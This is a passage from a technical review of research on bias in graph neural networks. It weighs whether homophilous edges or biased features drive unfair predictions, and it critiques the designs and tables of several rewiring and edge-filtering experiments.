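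Their method works on pairs of people. For a pair from the same group, it looks for a similar pair from different groups and borrows that pair's status, and it does the reverse for a mixed pair. But the borrowed statuses can contradict each other. For example, if the method reversed the status of all three pairs among two members of group A and one member of group B, the two members of A would belong to different groups, yet each would belong to the same group as the member of B. That is impossible with only two groups, so the altered graph may not describe any situation in which people's groups had been different.

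Guo and colleagues, whose diagram appears above, object that flipped attributes and generated graphs can both be unrealistic, so they search the training data for real people to use as counterfactuals. If a college rejected a woman, for example, they would look for a man with a similar background. The man is real, but the quality of the comparison depends on judging well which parts of the background should match. If the two must also have similar friends, the comparison excludes any effect that gender has through friendships.

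### Why the history of a network is hard to recover

Asking where the bias comes from raises a problem that social scientists have studied for decades. Friends tend to behave alike, either because they influence each other or because similar people become friends. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) illustrates the problem with two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Joey's example may have inspired Ian. Or a shared taste for thrills may have led them to meet on a roller coaster and later to jump. It is also possible that the bridge was collapsing, which gave them both a reason to jump.

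Shalizi and Thomas prove that data on friendships and behaviour generally can't separate influence from homophily based on a hidden trait:

1. Joey's past behaviour is evidence about Joey's hidden trait.
2. Because the trait affects who becomes friends, Joey's trait is evidence about Ian's.
3. Ian's trait affects Ian's later behaviour.

Joey's past behaviour therefore predicts Ian's later behaviour even if Joey has no influence on Ian. Assuming that all relationships are linear doesn't solve the problem, and neither does controlling for recorded characteristics that fail to capture the trait. Researchers can separate the two explanations if the data include either the traits that affect behaviour or the traits that affect friendship. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) notes that such data are expensive and rarely available. It adds that friends often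 share surroundings that affect them both. For instance, two friends who stop repaying their loans in the same month may both have lost their jobs when a factory closed.

The opposite confusion is also possible. Shalizi and Thomas show that influence in a homophilous network can make a trait strongly predict behaviour that it does not cause. Suppose two groups have 1,000 members each, and 100 people, all in group A, take up a habit by chance. Each passes it on to five different friends. If 80% of those friends are in A, then 50% of A and 10% of B will have the habit. If the friends are split evenly, the figures are 35% and 25%. Homophily widens the gap in true labels from 10 points to 40, although membership of A does not itself make a person more likely to take up the habit.

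Where friendships influence people's later outcomes, the causal diagram needs another arrow, from edges to later labels. Rewiring a dataset does not capture this influence, because the labels, which the original friendships helped to shape, stay the same. A bank that rewires its graph can learn how its model responds, but not whether more people would have repaid their loans if they had had different friends.

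A GNN can predict well whichever explanation is right, since friends' behaviour is informative either way. But the explanation matters for deciding who or what is responsible for a gap.

### Who holds which position

The view that homophily is the main source of bias goes back at least to *FairDrop* (2021), which proposes deleting edges at random, with same-group edges more likely to be deleted. It states that the homophily of sensitive attributes "directly influences the prediction and introduces inequalities". Marey and colleagues cite a December 2025 journal paper for the stronger term "root cause". *Towards Fair Graph Representation Learning in Social Networks* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), which seems to be an earlier version of that paper by the same six authors, more cautiously calls social homophily "a fundamental reason" for the unfairness of GNNs.

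The argument rests on a theorem about one step of a GCN. For people in the same group, the expected representation depends on the average features of their neighbours, and individual representations cluster more tightly around that expected value as people have more neighbours. Zhang and colleagues conclude that representations become strongly correlated with group. But the theorem holds at any level of homophily. If edges ignored groups, or if features had the same distribution in both groups, the two clusters would have the same centre and would not distinguish the groups. The theorem therefore supports their conclusion only when there is feature bias as well as homophily. The separation formula also requires both.

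Their data are also a poor match for a claim about social networks, because Credit, German and Bail are all similarity graphs. They describe homophily of 0.5 or more as typically high, but Credit would exceed 0.5 even if its edges ignored age. For Bail they report 0.536, which is close to chance, as is the earlier figure of 0.52. Their figure is slightly higher, apparently because they link each defendant to themselves.

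In *MAPPING*, Song and Palanisamy (2024) attribute most of the bias to features and say that edges and message passing mainly amplify it. They base this on an experiment with synthetic data in which they varied the two sources separately. If they are right, rewiring should reduce ΔSP when the features are biased and do little when the features are unbiased, as in the two versions of the group network.

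Qian and colleagues' complaint that edges are uninformative is about benchmarks more than GNNs in general. Where edges are uninformative, as they seem to be in the similarity graphs, a lender could delete them without losing accuracy, so whether they cause bias would matter much less in practice.

Marey and colleagues argue that homophily matters but is not enough to explain unfairness. Two networks with the same homophily, they say, can lead to different gaps because one group is better connected or easier to reach. They generate graphs in which a setting β controls how strongly new nodes prefer their own group. They prove that raising β raises expected homophily, and they describe the procedure as a direct intervention on homophily. But β can also change other properties, such as the distance between groups, so a change in the gap may not come from homophily alone. They address this with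 statistical controls and say that a fully formal causal treatment is outside the scope of their work.

Their evidence comes from link prediction, where the rewiring question has to take another form because the labels are themselves edges, and changing all the edges would change the labels too. A more homophilous network also has a larger true difference between how often same-group pairs and mixed pairs connect. An accurate model would reproduce that difference, so its statistical parity gap would widen even if it treated equally likely links alike.

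## Experiments that change the edges

A rewiring experiment tests whether the gap between groups changes when a researcher changes the edges but keeps the features and labels fixed. Jiang and colleagues ran one on synthetic data, but they designed the data to fit their theorem. An experiment that also varies feature bias would be more useful, because the separation formula predicts that homophilous edges have little effect without it.

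### Biased features crossed with biased edges

Song and Palanisamy ran an experiment of this kind, and it is the basis for their view that features supply most of the bias. They generated 2,500 artificial people with two sensitive attributes, a major one and a minor one (they suggest race and age as an example). They then made two sets of features and two sets of edges:

- The biased features differ greatly between groups. For each attribute, the groups' means on one feature are at least 20 standard deviations apart, so that feature identifies a person's group almost with certainty.
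- The debiased features have the same distribution for everyone.
- The biased edges come from a model with two blocks of 500 and 2,000 people. People in the same block share an edge with probability 0.005, and people in different blocks practically never do.
- The debiased edges come from a random geometric graph, which scatters people at random points and joins those who are close together.

For each of the four combinations, they trained a GNN on 10% of the people, tested it on 80% and averaged the results of ten runs. The table shows the gaps in percentage points. The last column shows the distance correlation between the predictions and both attributes together, as a percentage. For each pair of people, this measure compares the difference in their predictions with the difference in their groups. It is zero if predictions and groups are independent.

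| Features | Edges | ΔSP, major | ΔEO, major | ΔSP, minor | ΔEO, minor | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debiased | Debiased | 10.5 | 12.6 | 6.0 | 8.4 | 12.6 |
| Debiased | Biased | 35.9 | 42.8 | 11.9 | 17.7 | 17.0 |
| Biased | Debiased | 15.4 | 8.9 | 29.2 | 36.2 | 26.8 |
| Biased | Biased | 35.8 | 18.7 | 11.6 | 0.6 | 27.5 |

Song and Palanisamy base their conclusion on the distance correlation, which is 14.2 points higher with biased features and 4.4 points higher with biased edges than in the fully debiased case (their text gives 4.14 for the latter, apparently a slip). The statistical parity gap follows a different pattern, as the next table shows.

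| Change | ΔSP, major | ΔSP, minor | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased edges, when features are debiased | +25.5 | +5.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased edges, when features are biased | +20.4 | −17.6 | +0.8 |
| Biased features, when edges are debiased | +5.0 | +23.2 | +14.2 |
| Biased features, when edges are biased | −0.1 | −0.3 | +10.5 |

The edges affected the major attribute's gap far more than the features did. For the minor attribute, biased edges widened the gap slightly when the features were debiased and narrowed it by more than half when the features were biased. Distance correlation obscures these differences because it combines both attributes into one number. With biased features, biased edges widened the major attribute's gap by 20 points and narrowed the minor attribute's by 18, but distance correlation rose by less than one point.

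The effects of biased features and biased edges also aren't additive. Biased features widened the minor attribute's gap by 23 points when the edges were debiased, but didn't widen it at all when the edges were biased. Whether a claim such as "most of the bias comes from features" holds therefore depends on the attribute, the measure, and whether the other source of bias is already present.

#### What the two sets of edges have in common

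The debiased edges have a sensitive homophily of 0.65 for the major attribute and 0.57 for the minor one, which sounds far from neutral. But the groups are unequal, with a minority of 20% for the major attribute and 28% for the minor one, so the chance levels are 0.68 and 0.60. The debiased edges are therefore about as neutral as edges can be. (The paper's appendix exchanges the names of the two attributes. The homophily that follows from its recipe matches the published figures only if they are exchanged back.)

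The biased edges are not extreme either. Their homophily values of 0.80 and 0.67 exceed chance by 37% and 18% of the maximum possible excess, compared with 90% for Pokec-z. Within a block, edges don't depend on either attribute. Homophily arises only because the minority group of the major attribute makes up 60% of the small block and 10% of the large one. The same thing happens in the trait network described earlier, where people connect for another reason and the groups happen to be unevenly distributed.

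The two graphs also differ in other ways. In the block model, people in the small block average 2.5 ties and people in the large block average 10, so the major attribute's minority averages 5.5 ties and its majority 9.2. In the geometric graph, everyone averages about eight ties, if the points lie in a unit square. Two neighbours of the same person are connected to each other more than half of the time in the geometric graph, but one time in 200 in the block model. Any of these differences could have affected the gaps.

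The gap of 36 points with debiased features is especially puzzling because, under the separation formula, averaging can't create a group difference where the features have none. One possible explanation is unequal numbers of ties, which can produce a gap without any such difference, as an earlier example showed. Another is that the model still received the sensitive attributes. Song and Palanisamy say they left these out in both cases with biased features, but don't say so for the cases with debiased features. If the attributes were among the inputs, the features were not really unbiased, and the formula would predict the rise from 10 points to 36.

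A second test on the same data fits this explanation. Song and Palanisamy gave a GCN the groups of between 0.3% and 20% of people and trained it to infer the other people's groups from the non-sensitive features, the edges and the labels. Biased features made the inference much easier. When the features were debiased, biased edges made little difference.

Song and Palanisamy don't describe how they made the labels, so the base-rate gap is unknown, and even a perfect model might have had a large ΔSP. They take the 6- and 10-point gaps that remained in the fully debiased case as support for the idea that message passing worsens bias, but they didn't train a feature-only model such as an MLP, which might have had the same gaps.

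### Editing the features or the edges of German

Song and Palanisamy's debiasing method, MAPPING, edits the features and then the edges. They also tested each step alone on the German credit data. The feature step removes gender and the features most closely tied to it, then reweights the rest to make gender hard to infer. The edge step learns a weight for each edge and deletes the edges with low weights. The table shows the mean and spread of ΔSP over ten runs for three kinds of GNN. GIN is a GNN that adds up the neighbours' values instead of averaging them.

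| Model | Original data | Edges edited | Features edited | Both edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 31.4 ± 9.5 | 25.7 ± 17.0 | 5.9 ± 2.3 | 4.5 ± 2.2 |
| GraphSAGE | 14.0 ± 8.4 | 16.8 ± 7.8 | 4.9 ± 4.8 | 3.7 ± 3.1 |
| GIN | 14.1 ± 10.6 | 18.1 ± 8.1 | 2.2 ± 1.5 | 2.2 ± 1.4 |

Editing the features nearly closed the gap for all three models, while editing the edges alone made no clear difference. The comparison is uneven, though, because MAPPING deleted only a small portion of the edges in the German dataset, and deleting more of them might have had a larger effect.

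In the column for edited features, the GCN's ΔSP fell from 31 points to 6, even though the edges were unchanged and had a sensitive homophily of 0.80. Its AUC fell only from 74.3 to 72.1, so the model was still useful. As the separation formula predicts, homophilous edges produced only a small gap when the features carried little bias. However, German is a similarity graph, and its edges add little to what the features already contain.

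### Extreme homophily with unbiased features

The clearest test of whether homophily alone can produce bias would combine very homophilous edges with features and labels unrelated to group. *Grad2Fair* (July 2026) includes two sets of artificial graphs designed roughly this way, following an earlier method. Each graph has 1,000 people in two equal groups, with ten features per person. The label depends on the third and fourth features plus random noise, so it should be unrelated to group.

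In the first set, AttrBias, the features are biased and the edges are fair. The groups' means on the first two features are 2μ apart, where μ runs from 1 to 7 and the standard deviation is 1. Any two people share an edge with probability 0.002, so each person has about two neighbours. In the second set, StruBias, the first two features have the same distribution in both groups, and the edges form tight communities, with an edge probability between 0.05 and 0.35 inside a community and 0.0001 between communities.

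*Grad2Fair* uses the graphs to test GradDist, a measure of bias for cases where people's groups are unknown. It doesn't report ΔSP or ΔEO for an ordinary GNN on either set. GradDist uses the gradients of a model's error for the people it misclassifies, which indicate how those people's data would change the model in training. If these gradients form two clusters, GradDist measures the distance between them. Across the seven graphs in each set, its correlation with the bias setting was 0.90 on AttrBias and 0.89 on StruBias.

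These correlations do not show that homophily alone produced bias. GradDist does not use the groups, so the two clusters could reflect something else. The seven graphs in StruBias also differ much more in how many ties people have than in homophily. If each community has 250 people, raising the probability of an edge inside it from 0.05 to 0.35 increases a person's neighbours inside the community from 12 to 87, but the share of edges that stay inside rises only from 99.4% to 99.9%.

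The communities may not even follow group lines. The paper forms them by ranking people on the sum of their first two features, which are unrelated to group. If the ranking covers everyone at once, each community will contain an even mix of the groups, and sensitive homophily will be about 0.5. Ranking people separately within each group could produce the "group isolation" that the paper describes, but the paper doesn't specify that the ranking was done this way.

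It would still be worth testing an ordinary GNN on these graphs. In AttrBias, averaging over two random neighbours should reduce the separation between the groups to 58% of its original size, and in StruBias there is no separation to increase. Since the labels are also unrelated to group, the separation formula predicts that averaging will add little or no gap in either dataset. A large gap on StruBias would be good evidence that homophily can create bias by itself.

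### Rewiring for accuracy

Much of the research on rewiring is for purposes other than fairness, usually to reduce over-smoothing, in which repeated averaging makes all nodes' representations alike, and over-squashing, in which information from many distant nodes has to pass through a few edges. Adding or moving edges can reduce both and make a GNN more accurate.

Wang, Fesser and Weber (2026), in *Balancing Fairness and Accuracy in Graph Learning via Fairness-Constrained Rewiring*, found that standard rewiring techniques improve accuracy but reduce fairness, because they reinforce biases already present in a graph's structure. They also note that rewiring meant to improve fairness can reduce accuracy. Their method adds a fairness constraint to the standard techniques to balance the two.

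When base rates differ, rising accuracy alone can widen ΔSP, so a wider ΔSP after such rewiring would be ambiguous. Wang and colleagues address part of this problem with topological bias, which measures the bias in people's relationships separately from the bias in their features. A researcher can use such a measure to check whether the edges became more biased, regardless of how the predictions changed. But because it measures the graph, a rise in it doesn't show how many people received a worse decision.

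### Balancing each neighbourhood

Lin and colleagues propose BeMap, a method that directly targets same-group edges. During message passing, it uses only a sample of each person's neighbours, chosen to represent the groups as equally as possible. Lin and colleagues report that this reduced bias significantly while accuracy stayed competitive.

Balancing a user's neighbours is difficult in a very homophilous network. According to Yang and colleagues' counts, 63% of the users in Pokec-z have no neighbour in the other region, so no sample of their existing neighbours can be balanced. The remaining users have about 2.4 neighbours in the other region on average. A balanced sample would therefore leave them with about five ties, whereas the average user has 18.

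Having fewer ties also reduces averaging. With two equal groups and a homophily of 0.95, the separation formula gives a factor of 3.9 for 18 neighbours and 2.2 for five, so deleting 13 neighbours at random would remove a good part of the effect. If the five neighbours were split evenly between the groups, the factor would be 0.4. Balancing the neighbours should therefore help more than deleting ties alone, but only a comparison with a random sample of the same size can show how much of an improvement comes from each change.

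### Deleting edges at random as a control

*Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (August 2026) includes this control. Because the method targets only same-group edges that are well placed to spread information, it treats an edge as bias-prone if it meets two conditions:

1. Both people belong to the same group.
2. At least one of them is a hub, or the two have a neighbour in common.

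At each message-passing step, the method drops a bias-prone edge with a probability of 0.1 to 0.3 and otherwise multiplies its weight by 0.7 to 0.9, so the edge keeps between 49% and 81% of its weight on average. This is a mild intervention. On Pokec-n, even if every same-group edge were bias-prone, the share of total weight on same-group edges would only fall from 0.96 to between 0.92 and 0.95.

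The definition of a hub is also broad. The threshold is between the 40th and 60th percentiles for number of ties, so roughly half of all people are hubs. Suppose the less connected half hold 20% of all edge ends. If people formed ties regardless of how many they already had, only 4% of edges would join two people from that half, and the other 96% would count as hub edges. In practice, the "bias-prone" edges would then be nearly the same set as the same-group edges.

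The next table compares five versions of the method by ΔSP, averaged over ten runs. All but the first add a training penalty on the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities. Income is a similarity graph made from US census data, with race as the sensitive attribute and an income above $50,000 as the label.

| Dataset | Bias-prone edges, no penalty | Penalty, no filter | Penalty, random edges | Penalty, all same-group edges | Penalty, bias-prone edges |
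|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | 6.54 | 9.20 | 7.43 | 4.44 | 2.29 |
| German | 4.47 | 1.74 | 2.12 | 1.60 | 3.12 |
| Credit | 8.91 | 1.06 | 1.18 | 0.61 | 1.48 |
| Income | 21.84 | 2.88 | 3.25 | 2.60 | 3.38 |
| Pokec-n | 0.57 | 1.42 | 1.06 | 1.19 | 1.11 |

On four of the five datasets, filtering the same number of edges at random gave a slightly smaller gap than filtering bias-prone edges. On German, Credit and Income, the gap was smaller still with no filtering. Only the NBA results support the paper's conclusion that its gains come from targeting the right edges.

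Even the NBA result is doubtful. The bias-prone filter had a ΔSP of 2.3 there, against 7.4 for the random filter, but ΔEO was almost the same (9.1 and 9.2). The 2.3 also came from settings chosen by searching over many combinations. Ten nearby settings in the paper's sensitivity analysis had gaps from 4.8 to 9.3 points, about the same as the random filter's. In that analysis, raising the edge-dropping probability from 0.1 to 0.3 widened the gap on NBA from 4.9 to 8.5 points, although the gap would be expected to narrow if bias-prone edges caused it.

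The penalty already keeps the gap small, leaving little for the filter to reduce, so the results don't show that edges are harmless. On Income, for example, adding the penalty to the filtered model reduced ΔSP from 21.8 to 3.4. A better test would compare the model with and without the filter, using no penalty in either case. The paper's plain GCN comes closest to this, with a ΔSP of 14.7 on Income, but it differs from the filtered model in other parts of its design and is 12 points less accurate.

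The results also don't establish that hubs and shared neighbours matter. Filtering all same-group edges did better than filtering only the bias-prone ones on three datasets and worse on two, and most of these differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

### A thousand graphs for link prediction

Studies of real graphs can compare only a handful of networks, which differ in many ways at once. Marey and colleagues avoid this by generating their own. Their generator adds people one at a time. A newcomer links to an existing person with a probability proportional to

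d + (e^β − 1) if the two belong to the same group, and d otherwise

where d is the existing person's number of ties and β sets the preference for one's own group. With β = 0, newcomers simply favour people with many ties. A second setting, α, is the share of people in one of the groups.

Marey and colleagues fitted three versions of the generator to networks of political blogs, Facebook friends and scientific co-authors. In the Facebook and co-author versions, a newcomer first picks one contact by the rule above and then links mainly to people around that contact. The artificial networks match the real ones closely on chance-corrected homophily (0.81 in the real blog network and 0.82 in the artificial one) but less closely on other properties. For example, the real Facebook users have 52 ties on average, while the artificial ones have 33.

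For each version, the researchers varied α and β over a 32-by-32 grid, giving 1,024 graphs per random seed. They hid a fifth of the edges, trained three standard link-prediction models (a GCN, node2vec and a matrix factorisation) on the rest, and had each model recommend ten new contacts to every person. They measured fairness over pairs of people, using the statistical parity gap, which compares how readily a model predicts ties within groups and between groups.

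They then trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, to predict each model's gap from measures of the graph's structure. R², which is 1 when the measures account for all the variation, was at least 0.99 for statistical parity and between 0.91 and 0.97 for equal opportunity. Chance-corrected homophily alone achieved between 81% and 97% of the R² obtained with all the measures for statistical parity, and between 89% and 97% for equal opportunity.

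Those relationships are very strong, but the true difference that a link predictor has to reproduce also grows with homophily. This explains part of the result for statistical parity. The equal opportunity results are harder to dismiss because that measure counts only ties that exist.

#### Other differences at the same level of homophily

To find out whether anything besides homophily matters, Marey and colleagues generated 256 graphs per version and added six methods designed to be fair. For each structural measure, they removed the part that homophily could account for:

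1. Rank the graphs by the structural measure, by the model's gap and by homophily.
2. Fit a straight line that predicts the first two rankings from the homophily ranking.
3. Correlate what is left of the two.

Some measures were still related to the gap. The three they highlight are differences between the groups in how concentrated ties are among a few members, how mixed members' neighbourhoods are and how easily information reaches members. The relationships were strongest and most consistent for statistical parity, but for equal opportunity they changed direction between models or networks.

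This supports Marey and colleagues' view that homophily is not the whole explanation, but the design makes it impossible to tell which other property is responsible. Apart from chance, the graphs differ only in α and β. Homophily depends mainly on β, so after controlling for homophily, most of the remaining variation comes from α, the relative size of the groups. Any structural measure that changes with group size will then be related to the gap, so the three measures could all reflect the same cause.

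One of the three is also closely related to homophily. For each person, it equals

1 − 2 × |share of neighbours in group 1 − ½|

which is 1 for an even mix, 0.4 for an 80:20 mix and 0 if all neighbours belong to one group. It is therefore a version of local homophily that treats both extremes alike. An effect of this measure would show that the distribution of same-group ties matters as well as their overall share, a point that Loveland and colleagues had made for node classification.

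The generator also can't change homophily without changing how ties are distributed within a group, because raising β spreads them more evenly among its members. Setting β = 2 adds 6.4 to the weight of everyone in the newcomer's group. A same-group person with ten ties then has a weight of 16.4 and one with two ties has 8.4, so the person with ten ties is about twice as likely to gain the new tie. With β = 0, that person would be five times as likely.

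The fairness methods did well on some kinds of network and poorly on others. On the blog graphs, DeBayes, MORAL and FLIP had higher accuracy and a smaller statistical parity gap. On the co-authorship graphs, only DeBayes truly improved both fairness measures. Across graphs of the same kind of network, each method's fairness varied much more than its accuracy. A method's results on one or two benchmark graphs may therefore be a poor guide to its performance on others.

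#### What carries over to node classification

Marey and colleagues did not test node classification, and the size of their effects shouldn't carry over to it. There, the labels stay the same when the edges change, so more homophily doesn't automatically increase the true difference between groups. The generated people have no features other than their group, so these graphs can't show how homophily and feature bias combine.

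The warning about other structural differences should carry over better to GNNs, because the effect of averaging also depends on how many ties each group has. The same approach could also test the claim about GNNs on thousands of graphs instead of six, if the generator also varied feature bias and the base-rate gap.

### What else changes with the edges

All these experiments bear on the rewiring question. None of them addresses the counterfactual question, because nobody worked out how a person's features and ties would have developed in the other group. They can't answer the origin question either, because the labels in the real datasets were already fixed and the artificial datasets have no history.

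The experiments answer different versions of the rewiring question. Song and Palanisamy's four combinations show how one pair of edge sets affected one artificial population. The random control in *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* tests whether the choice of edges to weaken matters in a model that already has a fairness penalty. The filter may act only in training, since the method doesn't need people's groups for prediction. If so, the experiment changes what the model learns but not whose data it averages when it makes predictions. Marey and colleagues answer the question only for link prediction.

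If the gap shrinks after rewiring, the edges as a whole contributed to the gap. Attributing the reduction to homophily is harder, because rewiring usually changes at least three other things.

The first is the number of ties. Suppose everyone has eight neighbours in their own group and two in the other. Deleting six same-group ties balances the neighbourhood but shrinks it from ten neighbours to four, which increases the random noise in the average by about half. The loss can also be uneven. In Pokec-z, the larger region has 1.84 times as many users as the smaller one. Each cross-region tie has one end in each region, so the average user in the smaller region has 1.84 times as many of these ties as the average user in the larger region. Balancing neighbourhoods by deletion would therefore leave users in the smaller region with more ties on average, and that difference can itself produce a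 gap.

Label homophily changes as well. If 70% of one group and 30% of the other would repay a loan, two people from the same group have the same label 58% of the time, and two people from different groups 42% of the time. If the groups are the same size, lowering sensitive homophily from 0.8 to 0.5 lowers label homophily from 0.55 to 0.50, even if people never considered reliability when they chose their friends. The edges become less useful for prediction, so accuracy can fall, and ΔSP may fall with it for that reason alone.

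These side effects also occur when nobody is trying to change a model's fairness. *FROG* (2025) studies requests to delete data from a graph, such as when a user asks a company to delete their data. It finds that existing methods for handling these requests can alter the graph's homophily and introduce bias, and proposes adding edges to compensate.

Swapping edges in pairs would avoid most of these problems. If one edge joins two people in group A who would repay, and another joins two people in group B who would repay, the swap replaces them with two edges, pairing each person from A with a different person from B. Everyone keeps the same number of ties, and every edge still joins two people who would repay, but two same-group edges have become mixed. Repeating this across a graph would lower sensitive homophily without changing the number of ties or label homophily. It would still break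 up some circles of friends, and it requires knowing the labels, so it is more a research tool than a remedy. Neither Song and Palanisamy nor *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* uses this design.
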